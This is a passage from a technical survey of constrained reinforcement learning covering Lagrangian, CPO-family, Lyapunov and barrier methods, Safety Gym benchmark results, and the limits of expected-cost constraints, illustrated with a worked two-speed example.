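| Optimistic (Ding, Wei and colleagues) | Exact gradients, unique optimal state occupancies, runs can start in every state | Grows with log(1/ε), but the constant depends on the problem |
| Near-full solution at each price (Lu and colleagues) | Exact gradients, several constraints | 1/ε² gradient evaluations |
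| One policy update per price (Lu and colleagues) | Exact gradients, several constraints, good first policy | 1/ε^3.5 gradient evaluations |
| Regularised, with exploration (Müller and colleagues) | Unknown environment, finite table of states | 1/ε¹⁴ runs |
| Regularised, with exploration (Tran and colleagues) | The same | 1/ε⁶ runs |

At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, 1/ε^3.5 is about 3,200 and 1/ε⁶ is a million. The rates for an unknown environment are therefore still far from practical, but they are upper bounds, so an algorithm may do better.

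### When safe runs cancel unsafe ones

A last policy that converges does not protect anyone from the policies that came before it. If the agent learns in the real world, each of those policies can do harm. Many theorems measure that harm by the total violation over K runs with policies π_1, …, π_K:

Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d).

In this sum, a run below the limit offsets a run above it. Suppose the two-speed agent alternates between p = 0 and p = 0.6. Its expected costs are 0 and 6, so the total violation is zero after every second run. Its expected returns are 10 and 16, which average 13, the best feasible return. By both measures the agent has learned perfectly, even though every second policy incurs twice the permitted cost. In an example from Müller and colleagues, a vehicle that hits a wall in one run does not make up for it by driving overcautiously in the next.

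The stronger measure counts only the excess:

Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

For the alternating agent it grows by 3 every two runs. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that it is never smaller than the first sum, so a bound on it is at least as informative.

An algorithm that keeps oscillating cannot keep the stronger total small, because it exceeds the limit in every cycle. Müller and colleagues therefore add entropy and a quadratic term in the price to damp the oscillation, and use optimistic estimates to encourage exploration. Theirs was the first efficient primal-dual algorithm proven to make the stronger total grow more slowly than the number of runs, K. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) gives their rate as K^0.93 and aims for √K, the best possible. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues had already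 reached √K by adjusting only the prices, in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), but their algorithm needed too much computation.

Ignoring constants, a rate of √K allows a total excess of 1,000 over a million runs, so at most 10,000 runs (1%) can exceed the limit by more than 0.1. A rate of K^0.93 allows a total of about 380,000, which is enough for every run to exceed the limit by 0.38.

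An agent needs prior knowledge to avoid violations altogether. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove that an agent that knows a strictly safe policy from the start can keep the violation at zero with probability as close to one as desired. Its shortfall in reward still grows only as √K. The agent makes optimistic assumptions about rewards and pessimistic ones about costs. In the two-speed example, it could begin with "always slow". While its data were still consistent with a cost of 1.5 per fast step, it would keep p at or below 0.2. It would then raise p towards 0.3 as further runs brought this pessimistic estimate down towards 1.

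Liu and colleagues give a primal-dual algorithm that keeps the total violation below a fixed bound, however many runs follow, even if the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists. However, Müller and colleagues report that the earlier bounds for efficient algorithms of this kind allowed safe runs to cancel out unsafe ones.

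## Keeping each policy update within the limits

A robot arm that learns on a factory floor can damage itself or injure someone nearby at any stage of training. Achiam and colleagues therefore designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy during training within the limits or close to them. This also lets a developer stop training at any point and still have a usable policy.

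### Predicting a policy's cost before using it

To stay within a limit, the agent has to work out a new policy's expected cost before following it, using only data from runs of the current policy π. CPO does this by applying to cost the identity that Ding and colleagues' proof relies on.

Let V_C(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards under π. The cost advantage of an action is

A_C(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ E[V_C(s′)] − V_C(s),

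which is the extra cost of taking action a once and then returning to π. Now let the agent follow a new policy π′ and add up the discounted advantages along the run. Each V_C term cancels against the next one, except the first, which averages to J_C(π). This leaves

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[A_C(s, a)],

with states drawn from the occupancies of π′ and actions from π′.

How often π′ would visit each state is unknown, so CPO uses the occupancies of π instead. It can then estimate the average from existing runs by weighting each recorded action by π′(a | s)/π(a | s). In the two-speed example, the estimate is exact because there is only one state.

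The earlier problem with two doors, where going through both costs 1, shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose the agent currently goes through each door with probability 0.5, at an expected cost of 0.25, and considers raising both probabilities to 0.75. Raising either probability alone would add 0.125 to the cost. The estimate adds both increases to the current cost to get 0.5. The true cost is 0.5625, because the agent would also reach the second door more often. With a limit of 0.5, CPO would wrongly accept the new policy based on this estimate.

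The error here is the product of the two changes, 0.25 × 0.25. Halving both changes divides the error by four, so the estimate is reliable for small updates.

### How large the error can be

Achiam and colleagues bound the error for any pair of policies π and π′. Let D(s) be half the sum over actions of |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)|. They prove that the total difference between the two policies' state occupancies is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D(s) under π. The factor 1/(1 − γ) again arises because differences compound over a run.

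Let ε be the largest average cost advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring its sign. Multiplying the difference in occupancies by ε/(1 − γ) bounds the error in the predicted cost:

(2γε/(1 − γ)²) × (average of D).

CPO measures the size of an update by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π′(a | s)/π(a | s)) over actions drawn from π′. A standard inequality puts D(s) at or below the square root of half the KL divergence. If the KL divergence, averaged over states, is at most δ, a policy whose predicted cost meets the limit therefore satisfies

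J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, no policy's total cost can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the term to about 5,600ε, while their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

The bound is loose because it has to hold even in the worst-case environment. In the two-door problem, a δ of 0.01 lets each probability move only about 0.07 from 0.5, and the resulting error is about 0.005.

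A stricter update would enforce the limit exactly by adding the worst-case error to the predicted cost. If the first policy were feasible and the advantages were exact, every later policy would also be feasible, and the reward would never fall. But the steps would be tiny. If γ is 0.995, ε is 0.1 and the current policy is 5 below its limit, the KL divergence could be at most about 0.0000008, even if the predicted cost did not change. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the δ in the experiments.

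CPO therefore drops the worst-case term. It maximises the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the average KL divergence at or below δ. The policies that meet the KL condition form the trust region.

### The CPO update

A network with thousands of parameters makes even this problem hard to solve exactly, so CPO approximates it near the current parameters. Let x be the change in θ, u the gradient of the reward, v the gradient of the cost and c = J_C(π) − d the current violation. The approximate problem is

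maximise u·x, subject to c + v·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where the matrix H describes how quickly the action probabilities change with θ. This problem is convex. When the trust region limits the step, the solution points in the direction H⁻¹(u − λv), where λ is the price of the cost constraint. CPO calculates this price afresh at every update, so it does not lag behind the cost as it can in a primal-dual method. With one constraint, there is an explicit formula for the price.

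Inverting H directly would take too much computation, so CPO uses an iterative approximation, the conjugate gradient method. CPO then checks the proposed policy against the original cost estimate and trust region, and shortens the step if either check fails.

In the two-speed example with δ = 0.01, CPO starts at p = 0.2, where the cost is 2. The trust region limits the first update, which raises p to about 0.263. The cost limit restricts the second, which would still raise p to about 0.302, slightly above the allowed 0.3, because the cost is not quite linear in θ. CPO therefore shortens the step. The policy then approaches p = 0.3 from below, without circling it as the plain primal-dual method does.

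Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step in the trust region can bring it back. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest:

x = −√(2δ/(vᵀH⁻¹v)) H⁻¹v.

Starting from p = 0.6 in the two-speed example, CPO takes four of these recovery steps, lowering p to about 0.32, before it can optimise reward again.

Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by raising the costs, a technique called cost shaping. A second network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. CPO adds this probability to the cost of the current step and applies the original limit to the larger total. The agent therefore incurs a cost before it reaches the unsafe state.

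### CPO in simulation

Achiam and colleagues used the Circle task from the fixed-penalty comparison and a second task, Gather, in which the agent received a reward of 10 for each apple and a cost of 1 for each bomb it touched. They trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only. They repeated each experiment with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other agents.

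CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations, and almost exactly on it in the two point-mass tasks. An algorithm that ignored the constraint exceeded the limit in all of them. However, except in the point-mass Gather task, these results are for the shaped cost. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO nearly met the limits without shaping, and shaping corrected most of the remaining error.

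The primal-dual baseline used the same kind of trust-region step but carried its Lagrange multiplier over from one update to the next. It usually ended with a feasible policy, but it exceeded the limit during training. On Ant-Circle, for example, the constrained return spiked when the ant learned to run, around update 350, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough.

Starting with a high multiplier did not solve the problem. In the point-mass tasks, an initial multiplier of 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its return. Achiam and colleagues argue that it would not have prevented the spike on Ant-Circle either, because the multiplier can fall before the agent discovers a new behaviour that raises the constrained return. However, their baseline used the plain multiplier update, not the PID update that Stooke and colleagues later designed to respond faster.

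CPO also needed tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, the researchers had to give less weight to distant costs when estimating advantages, because otherwise the algorithm greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. The estimate of average cost can also be noisy because it may rely on few runs. In the humanoid task, each update used 50,000 steps in runs of up to 1,000 steps, which can mean as few as 50 runs.

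### Projecting back onto the limit

A recovery step that ignores reward can slow learning. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) avoids separate recovery steps by splitting every update in two. Its algorithm, PCPO, first takes the best trust-region step for reward, ignoring the cost limit. If the resulting policy exceeds the estimated cost limit, PCPO moves to the nearest policy that meets it.

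In the two-speed example, one PCPO update moves the policy from p = 0.6 to p ≈ 0.301, whereas CPO needs four recovery steps to get near the cost limit. But the PCPO update has a KL divergence of about 0.18, which is 18 times the trust-region bound δ = 0.01. The projection does not have to stay in the trust region, so the linear estimate of cost may be inaccurate at the new policy.

The guarantee reflects this risk. If the current policy is feasible, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO. If the policy exceeds its limit by b, the bound replaces δ with

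δ + b²/(2vᵀH⁻¹v),

so a larger violation allows a larger error after the update. The proof also assumes that the set of feasible policies is convex, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for a neural network.

In tests with five runs per task, PCPO had 66 times less constraint violation than CPO in the point-mass Circle task and 15 times less in the point-mass Gather task, for the same improvement in reward. The average reduction across all the tasks tested, including two traffic problems, was about 3.5 times.

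The results also depended on how PCPO measured the "nearest" policy. Using ordinary distance between parameters kept costs lower but made the reward fluctuate. Using KL divergence made the reward steadier, but a poor estimate of H could send the projection in the wrong direction.

### Updates without matrix inversion

CPO and PCPO both rely on an approximate inverse of H. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoid it by first choosing the new action probabilities directly, without regard to what the network can represent. If the current policy is feasible, the best update is

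π*(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( (A(s, a) − λA_C(s, a))/κ ),

where A is the reward advantage and κ is the price of moving away from the current policy. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, then trains the network to imitate π* by ordinary gradient descent. This removes two of CPO's sources of error, the Taylor approximations and the approximate inverse, but sampling error remains.

CPO's worst-case bound applies to π*, but not automatically to the network that approximates it. In practice, FOCOPS also keeps κ fixed and adjusts λ by the usual primal-dual rule instead of solving for their exact values, so λ can again lag behind the cost.

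Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six simulated robots with speed limits, using 10 random seeds. It achieved higher returns than CPO on all six, and its average costs exceeded the limit by no more than about 3%. On Ant-Circle, with a cost limit of 50, FOCOPS achieved a return of 966, compared with 391 for CPO, at almost the same cost.

Another first-order method, CUP, alternates between a reward step and a projection. Most algorithms use generalised advantage estimation, which blends predictions over several time spans to reduce noise but introduces some bias. CPO's theory uses exact advantages. CUP's main contribution, presented in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), is to extend the bounds to these blended estimates, which brings the theory closer to the working algorithm. An earlier version of the paper, *CUP* (2022), describes the new bounds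 as tighter than existing ones.

*CRPO* (2020) is the simplest alternative to CPO. It takes ordinary steps to increase reward while the policy is within its limits and steps to reduce cost when it is not, so it needs no Lagrange multiplier or projection. In the two-speed example, p rises past 0.3, falls back below it, and then stays within about one step of it.

CRPO provably approaches the best feasible policy. Its constraint violation shrinks as 1/√T over T updates, even with function approximation, compared with T^(−1/4) for an earlier primal-dual method. Ignoring constants, the violation after 10,000 updates is 0.01 for CRPO and 0.1 for the earlier method. But CRPO corrects a violation only after it has occurred, so it does not keep every policy feasible.

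All these methods assume an endless discounted run. In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) adapt the approach to runs of a fixed length, where the best policy usually depends on how many steps remain. They derive a version of the advantage identity with a separate policy for each step, and add a quadratic penalty that takes effect before the agent reaches its limit. The penalty leaves the solution unchanged if its weight and the Lagrange multipliers are large enough, but the required values aren't known in advance, so the algorithm adjusts the weight during training.

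### A cost allowance for every state

A different approach can keep every policy feasible without relying on small steps. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each state an allowance L(s) for all future cost. They take the idea from control theory, where a Lyapunov function tracks the energy that a system loses as it settles. With discounting, the policy must satisfy

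Σ_a π(a | s) [C(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

in every state. The expected cost now, plus the discounted allowance for what comes next, must fit into the current allowance. Following this rule from step to step keeps the expected total within the allowance for the first state. If that allowance is at most d, the policy is feasible.

To set the allowances, the algorithm starts from a feasible policy and spreads the unused part of the cost limit over the steps. Suppose the two-speed agent starts at p = 0.1, with a cost of 1 and a limit of 3. The unused 2 units amount to 0.2 per step after discounting, which makes the allowance 3. The rule becomes p + 0.9 × 3 ≤ 3, so p can rise to 0.3. The agent reaches the best stationary policy within the limit in one update.

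In larger problems, the algorithm improves the policy within these allowances, then recalculates them from the new policy. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy stays feasible and performs at least as well as the one before. They do not prove that the algorithm reaches the best feasible policy, since the allowances may rule it out. Their proof that the allowances include an optimal policy assumes that the starting policy is close enough to one, which is hard to check in advance. The feasibility proof also requires known transition probabilities, or learned estimates accurate enough to replace them.

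Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid, where a vehicle had to reach a goal while hitting no more than five obstacles on average. They varied the obstacle density and averaged the results over 20 trials. With known transition probabilities, their safe policy iteration always found a feasible policy with a good return. Lagrangian methods came close to the best return in most cases but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. When versions that used neural networks started from a random policy, they had to find a safe policy first, but every later policy in those experiments stayed safe.

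### Correcting violations faster

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, try to shorten the primal-dual method's violations. They point out that the same Lagrange multiplier can have very different effects depending on how strongly the cost responds to the policy's parameters. In the two-speed example, the slope of the cost in θ is 2.5 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.1 at p = 0.99, where the cost is highest, so a given multiplier pushes θ about 25 times less there.

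Their algorithm, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), adjusts for this slope. If the policy exceeds its limit by c and the cost has gradient v, the shortest step back to the limit, by a linear estimate, is −cv/‖v‖². CSPO aims for a fraction α of that step by raising the price from λ to

λ + αc/‖v‖².

The extra term is zero when the policy is feasible, so it does not change the solution of the constrained problem. It resembles the proportional term in Stooke and colleagues' PID rule, except that its strength depends on the slope. CSPO caps and smooths this strength because a noisy estimate of a small slope could otherwise produce a very large correction.

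Belouadah and colleagues prove that when the violation is above a certain threshold, a small enough step reduces it. The threshold is lower for larger α. Unlike CPO's theory, their result does not bound the violation of every policy.

| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Bounded violation after each update | Exact advantages, and a step in the trust region that meets the estimated limit |
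| PCPO | The same bound from a feasible policy, a looser one otherwise | Exact advantages, convex feasible set |
| FOCOPS | CPO's bound for the ideal update | Feasible current policy; the network must also imitate the update well |
| CUP | Bounds that allow for blended advantage estimates | No convex approximation needed |
| CRPO | Approaches the best policy, with violation shrinking as 1/√T | Proof uses natural-gradient steps |
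| Lyapunov method | Every policy feasible | Feasible start, known or accurately learned model |
| CSPO | Large violations shrink | Smooth returns, small steps |

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety problems, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. CSPO had the highest return of any method within the limit in all four navigation tasks, but it did not always lead in the running tasks. With the simulated HalfCheetah robot, FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 and CSPO 2,008, both within the limit. The researchers chose CSPO's α separately for navigation and running tasks, and an automatic rule for setting it did not consistently improve the return.

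The older methods did not reliably perform as their theoretical guarantees suggested. Over the last 100 of 500 training epochs, CPO's average cost was above the limit in at least four tasks, and reached 33.3 in one where a car had to press buttons. PCPO stayed within the limit on the ant robot but had a return of 1,729, compared with CPO's 3,056. IPO ended above the limit in eight of the nine tasks, even though its logarithmic barrier is meant to stop a policy from crossing it. This may be partly because the barrier can act only on an estimate of the cost.

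CSPO recovered from violations faster than the ordinary primal-dual method in every task. In PointGoal, where a point robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, it took about 3 epochs on average, compared with 7 for the ordinary method. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty without adjusting for the slope, recovered faster than CSPO on three of the running robots. CSPO still averaged 66 violations during training in PointGoal, compared with 112 for the ordinary method.

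## Safety limits in control tasks

Safety requirements often concern the probability of an accident, which an engineer cannot determine from a cost limit of 25, as in the CSPO comparison. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment policy that must keep the patient's risk of death below a set level. A limit on an expected return can express such a requirement exactly if the designer chooses the right cost and does not discount it.

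### From the probability of failure to an expected cost

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a policy as the probability that the agent enters an error state, and write this risk as a second return. To see how this works, let failure be an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Entering it costs 1 and every other step costs 0. A run then has a total cost of 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so without discounting

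J_C = 1 × Pr(failure) + 0 × Pr(no failure) = Pr(failure).

A limit of d = 0.001 allows failure in at most one run in a thousand. Geibel and Wysotzki used this kind of risk limit to control a tank that has random inflows and feeds a distillation column.

Many unsafe events do not end the run. A robot can cross a hazardous patch of floor and carry on. The usual choice is then a cost of 1 for every unsafe step, which makes the total cost N the number of unsafe steps. Since N is at least 1 in every run that contains an unsafe step,

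Pr(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[N] = J_C.

The bound can be very loose. If a robot that enters the patch always spends 50 steps there, a limit of 0.01 lets it enter in only one run in 5,000. A limit above 1 places no bound on the probability.

Discounting distorts both encodings because it weights a failure at step t by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 has a weight of 0.13, so a policy that fails at that step in 7% of runs still meets a limit of 0.01. Similarly, a robot that crashes with probability 0.1% on each step has a 63% chance of crashing within 1,000 steps, but its discounted cost is only 0.09. This is the probability of a crash in a run that has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, and so lasts 100 steps on average. It is the right figure for missions of about that length but far too low for much longer ones. Undiscounted totals over a fixed number of steps avoid the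 problem.

### Safety Gym and its successors

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks with per-step costs. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes its three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat floor, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. It must keep out of hazards, which are circles on the floor, and may also have to avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random before every run, so the robot cannot memorise a route.

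Each run lasts 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to an undiscounted total, and the researchers limited the expected total to 25 per run. A robot may therefore spend 2.5% of its time, on average, doing something unsafe, and a policy that touches a hazard in every run can still meet the limit. This limit suits minor incidents that do harm in proportion to their duration, but it would be a poor choice for collisions with people.

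In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after a software package it relied on stopped receiving updates. They added two robots, speed limits, more realistic camera images and tasks for several agents, and compared 16 algorithms in 54 environments. Several later studies take their baselines from OmniSafe, a software library of constrained algorithms.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation onto graphics processors. The benchmark has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In speed tests on three of the tasks, it reached about a million steps per second on two, compared with 3,000 to 20,000 for Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. That speed made it practical to repeat each experiment with ten random seeds.

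### Simple price updates against CPO

In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept costs closer to the limit than a primal-dual baseline did. Ray and colleagues, one of whom had led the work on CPO, found the opposite in Safety Gym when they compared it with two Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty weight on costs by the ordinary primal-dual rule. Their reference was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that here ignored costs. Averaged over all 18 constrained environments, CPO's excess over the limit was 59% of PPO's, compared with 3% and 2% for the two Lagrangian methods.

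CPO earned much more reward, with 78% of PPO's return compared with 24% and 33% for the Lagrangian methods. But Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below any that meets it, which is the right rule if the limit is a real requirement. They attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors in environments harder than those used in the 2017 tests. They also left out the cost shaping that had helped CPO in those tests. On Doggo, the Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit but barely performed the task, earning 0% and 5% of PPO's return.

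Comparisons from 2026 support part of this result. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO and seven constrained or penalised methods, but not CPO, on all 24 combinations of task and difficulty with a limit of 25.

| Method | Highest return within the limit | Share of settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian (ordinary price update) | 2 of 24 | 96% |
| FOCOPS | 6 of 24 | 83% |
| PPO with PID price update | 1 of 24 | 79% |
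| P3O (penalty that grows with violations) | 8 of 24 | 71% |
| CRPO | 3 of 24 | 58% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 of 24 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté (remaining allowance added to the state) | 1 of 24 | 25% |
| PPO, no constraint | 2 of 24 | 12% |

No method is currently best in all respects. The ordinary Lagrange multiplier update is still the most dependable way to meet the limit, though it seldom earns the most reward. CPO broke the limit in several tasks of the CSPO comparison, but in the tests on damaged robots described below, its reward and cost were similar to those of the Lagrangian methods.

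Small differences in score between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering one general PPO setting, which caps how far each update can move the policy, raised the reward of three methods on a box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been leading. They also found that the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds, the number Ray and colleagues used, and about 22% with five. The 2019 gap between 59% and 3% is still unlikely to be due to chance, since it is an average over 18 environments.

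### When only the final policy counts

These rankings compare policies at the end of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies do the same. A developer may also need every policy during training to meet the limit, or the final policy to keep meeting it after the environment changes.

Even when a final policy stays within a safety limit, that can be weak evidence that the training method enforces the limit. In two of the CRAX tasks at the lowest difficulty, a humanoid robot under a low ceiling and a walker on a hazardous path, PPO stayed within the limit even though it doesn't take the limit into account. The limit was so loose in these tasks that every method was bound to look safe. The tasks were harder when the robots had camera images instead of direct measurements. No method learned a useful policy in five of the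 eight tasks, and in the other three the robots earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the limit.

Tomilin and colleagues averaged each final policy's results over 128 runs, which is ample for estimating an average cost near 25 but too few for estimating the probability of a rare failure. If a policy completes 128 runs without a failure, its true failure probability could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

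Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. This agrees well with the theory, in which the best return is a concave function of the limit.

### Limits during training

Ray and colleagues recommended measuring safety over all of training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. A rate of 0.025 means that the average run met the limit of 25. By this measure, CPO incurred about 65% of PPO's cost and the Lagrangian methods about a quarter. The cost rate is easy to interpret, but safe runs can offset unsafe ones, so, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, a policy whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

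Tomilin and colleagues count only the excess over the limit, and their results include violations during training that a final score doesn't show. They compared PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest level of each task. In the task where a humanoid has to run below a speed limit, all four ended within the limit, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout training, and it had barely learned to run. P3O's cost exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average over training, so its average policy had more than twice the permitted cost. P3O had the best record for fast learning but the worst for violations. The PID version produced less excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method broke the limit, as Stooke and colleagues had designed it to do.

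Some of this excess is hard to avoid when an agent learns by trial and error, because it has to find out which actions are unsafe. Ray and colleagues add that an algorithm without a memory of past runs must keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning from them.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove that an agent can nevertheless keep every training policy feasible, with high probability, in an unknown environment. For a single cost, their method maximises

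J_0(θ) + η log(d − J_C(θ)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit, so it acts as a barrier. In the gradient, the cost has an effective price of η/(d − J_C), which rises as the margin shrinks. With η = 0.1 in the two-speed example, the best policy is p = 0.29. Its cost is 2.9, its return is 12.9, and the effective price is 0.1/0.1 = 1, the optimal Lagrange multiplier. A smaller η brings the policy closer to the limit.

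The agent has to start strictly inside the limit, where the logarithm is defined. It must also take small enough steps near the limit to avoid crossing it, and collect enough runs to estimate the remaining margin. Ni and Kamgarpour show that about 1/ε⁶ samples bring the final policy within ε of the best return, apart from an error due to the policy class. A comparable method that guarantees zero violation only on average needs about 1/ε⁴ samples. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, keeping every policy within the limit therefore takes 100 times as much data.

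This kind of guarantee depends on cautious steps and accurate estimates. IPO uses the same barrier, but in the CSPO comparison it usually ended above the limit.

### When the real environment differs from the training one

A policy that meets its limit in a simulator may break it on a real machine with more friction or a heavier load. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built the benchmark *safe-control-gym* for this problem. It adds repeatable disturbances to a robot's control inputs, sensor readings and inertia.

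In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) require the policy to meet the limit under every transition model in a set the designer specifies. Among the policies that do, the agent looks for the one with the highest worst-case reward. If fast steps in the two-speed example could cost up to 1.5, a similar rule would hold the agent at p = 0.2, for a return of 12 instead of 13.

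Sun and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly searches a set of models for the one that is worst for the current policy, takes a trust-region step to improve reward, and projects the result back onto the worst-case limit. They avoid a primal-dual method partly because worst-case returns can create a duality gap. In a gambling problem and on the slippery Frozen-Lake grid, the robust algorithm met the constraint, while PCPO, trained on the nominal model, violated it. In a third small problem, both met the constraint and the robust algorithm achieved higher reward. In the Point Gather task with added random noise, the robust policy met the constraint and achieved much higher reward than CPO or PCPO. The algorithm protects only against models in the designer's set, and larger sets generally reduce reward more.

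An environment can also change while the agent is learning. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested three such cases with five seeds each. A simulated cheetah ran under a speed limit of 3.2 metres per second and lost or regained a leg every million steps. An ant robot did the same with pairs of legs. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping over a mug of coffee. Its task changed every two million steps, and its cost on each step was the mug's tilt in degrees.

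Safe EWC, one of the paper's own methods, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and penalises changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. In the table, cost is the total during training, averaged over tasks.

| Method | Cheetah: reward, cost | Ant: reward, cost | Arm: success rate, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079, 7,368 | 3,282, 9,181 | 89%, 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536, 496 | 2,709, 886 | 85%, 68,818 |
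| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554, 831 | 2,676, 1,010 | 12%, 55,758 |
| PPO with PID price update | 1,488, 577 | 2,689, 801 | 1%, 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631, 393 | 2,690, 312 | 14%, 25,014 |

The constrained methods cut costs on the two running robots by roughly 90%. On the arm, the methods with the lowest costs rarely completed the task, and costs varied so much between runs that only large differences are meaningful. Safe EWC's advantage on the ant is clear, but the comparison is not quite fair, because a method with a limit is allowed costs up to that limit, while Safe EWC penalises every unit of cost.

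Safety violations rose when the task changed, even though the rule about speed or the mug stayed the same. CPO's violations jumped both times the arm switched from the tap to the button. Relearning the task had apparently overwritten the careful behaviour. Coursey and colleagues also told their agents when each change happened, whereas a robot in the field would have to detect the damage itself.

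Applying a limit late in training can cause similar problems. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without a constraint for half of the steps, then switched to a constrained method. In a task where an arm has to reach past hazards, every method except FOCOPS ended over the limit.

Most algorithms predict the total future cost from each state, and those predictions become wrong everywhere when a hazard moves. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, split the prediction in two. One network estimates how often the agent will later meet each feature of the environment, much like an occupancy measure that starts from the current state and action. A separate set of weights gives the cost of each feature. When a hazard moves, the agent can update the weights first and keep the network's estimates for the time being. In a two-dimensional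 maze with a cost limit of 5, the agent adapted within a few interactions. It still has to revise the network's estimates as it learns a new route, because they depend on the old policy.

### Hazards that the cost function leaves out

A policy can meet its limit and still be dangerous, because the limit applies only to what the designer chose to measure. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, for example, the room contains a vase, but hitting it does not count towards the limit, so a robot can hit the vase in every run and still get a perfect safety score.

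In the coffee mug task, the cost at each step is the mug's current tilt, and the run continues after the mug falls. An arm that knocks the mug over and stands it up again therefore has a lower total cost than one that leaves it lying there, even though both spilled the coffee. A cost of 1 for the first spill and 0 at every other step would fix this, and the expected undiscounted cost return would then equal the probability of a spill.

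Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that designers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a separate cost function will transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against striking people still applies when a robot switches to building a different product, even though the reward for building the old one is then of little use.

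The reply is more persuasive about the rule than about the behaviour. In Coursey and colleagues' experiment, the mug's cost function carried over unchanged, but CPO's violations still jumped at the switch. Keeping cost separate from reward lets a designer correct a faulty cost function without redesigning the task, but someone has to notice the fault first. The cost return cannot reveal it, because a hazard with no cost adds nothing to the total. Finding such hazards requires a separate record of what went wrong, such as damage reports or human reviews of the runs.

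## What a limit on an average permits

Even if a cost function covers every hazard, a limit on expected cost applies only to the average over runs, so cautious runs can offset disastrous ones. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that a policy that mixes rare catastrophes with frequent excess caution can be optimal under such a limit. A better algorithm would not fix this, because the policy correctly solves the problem the designer specified.

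### Three policies with the same average

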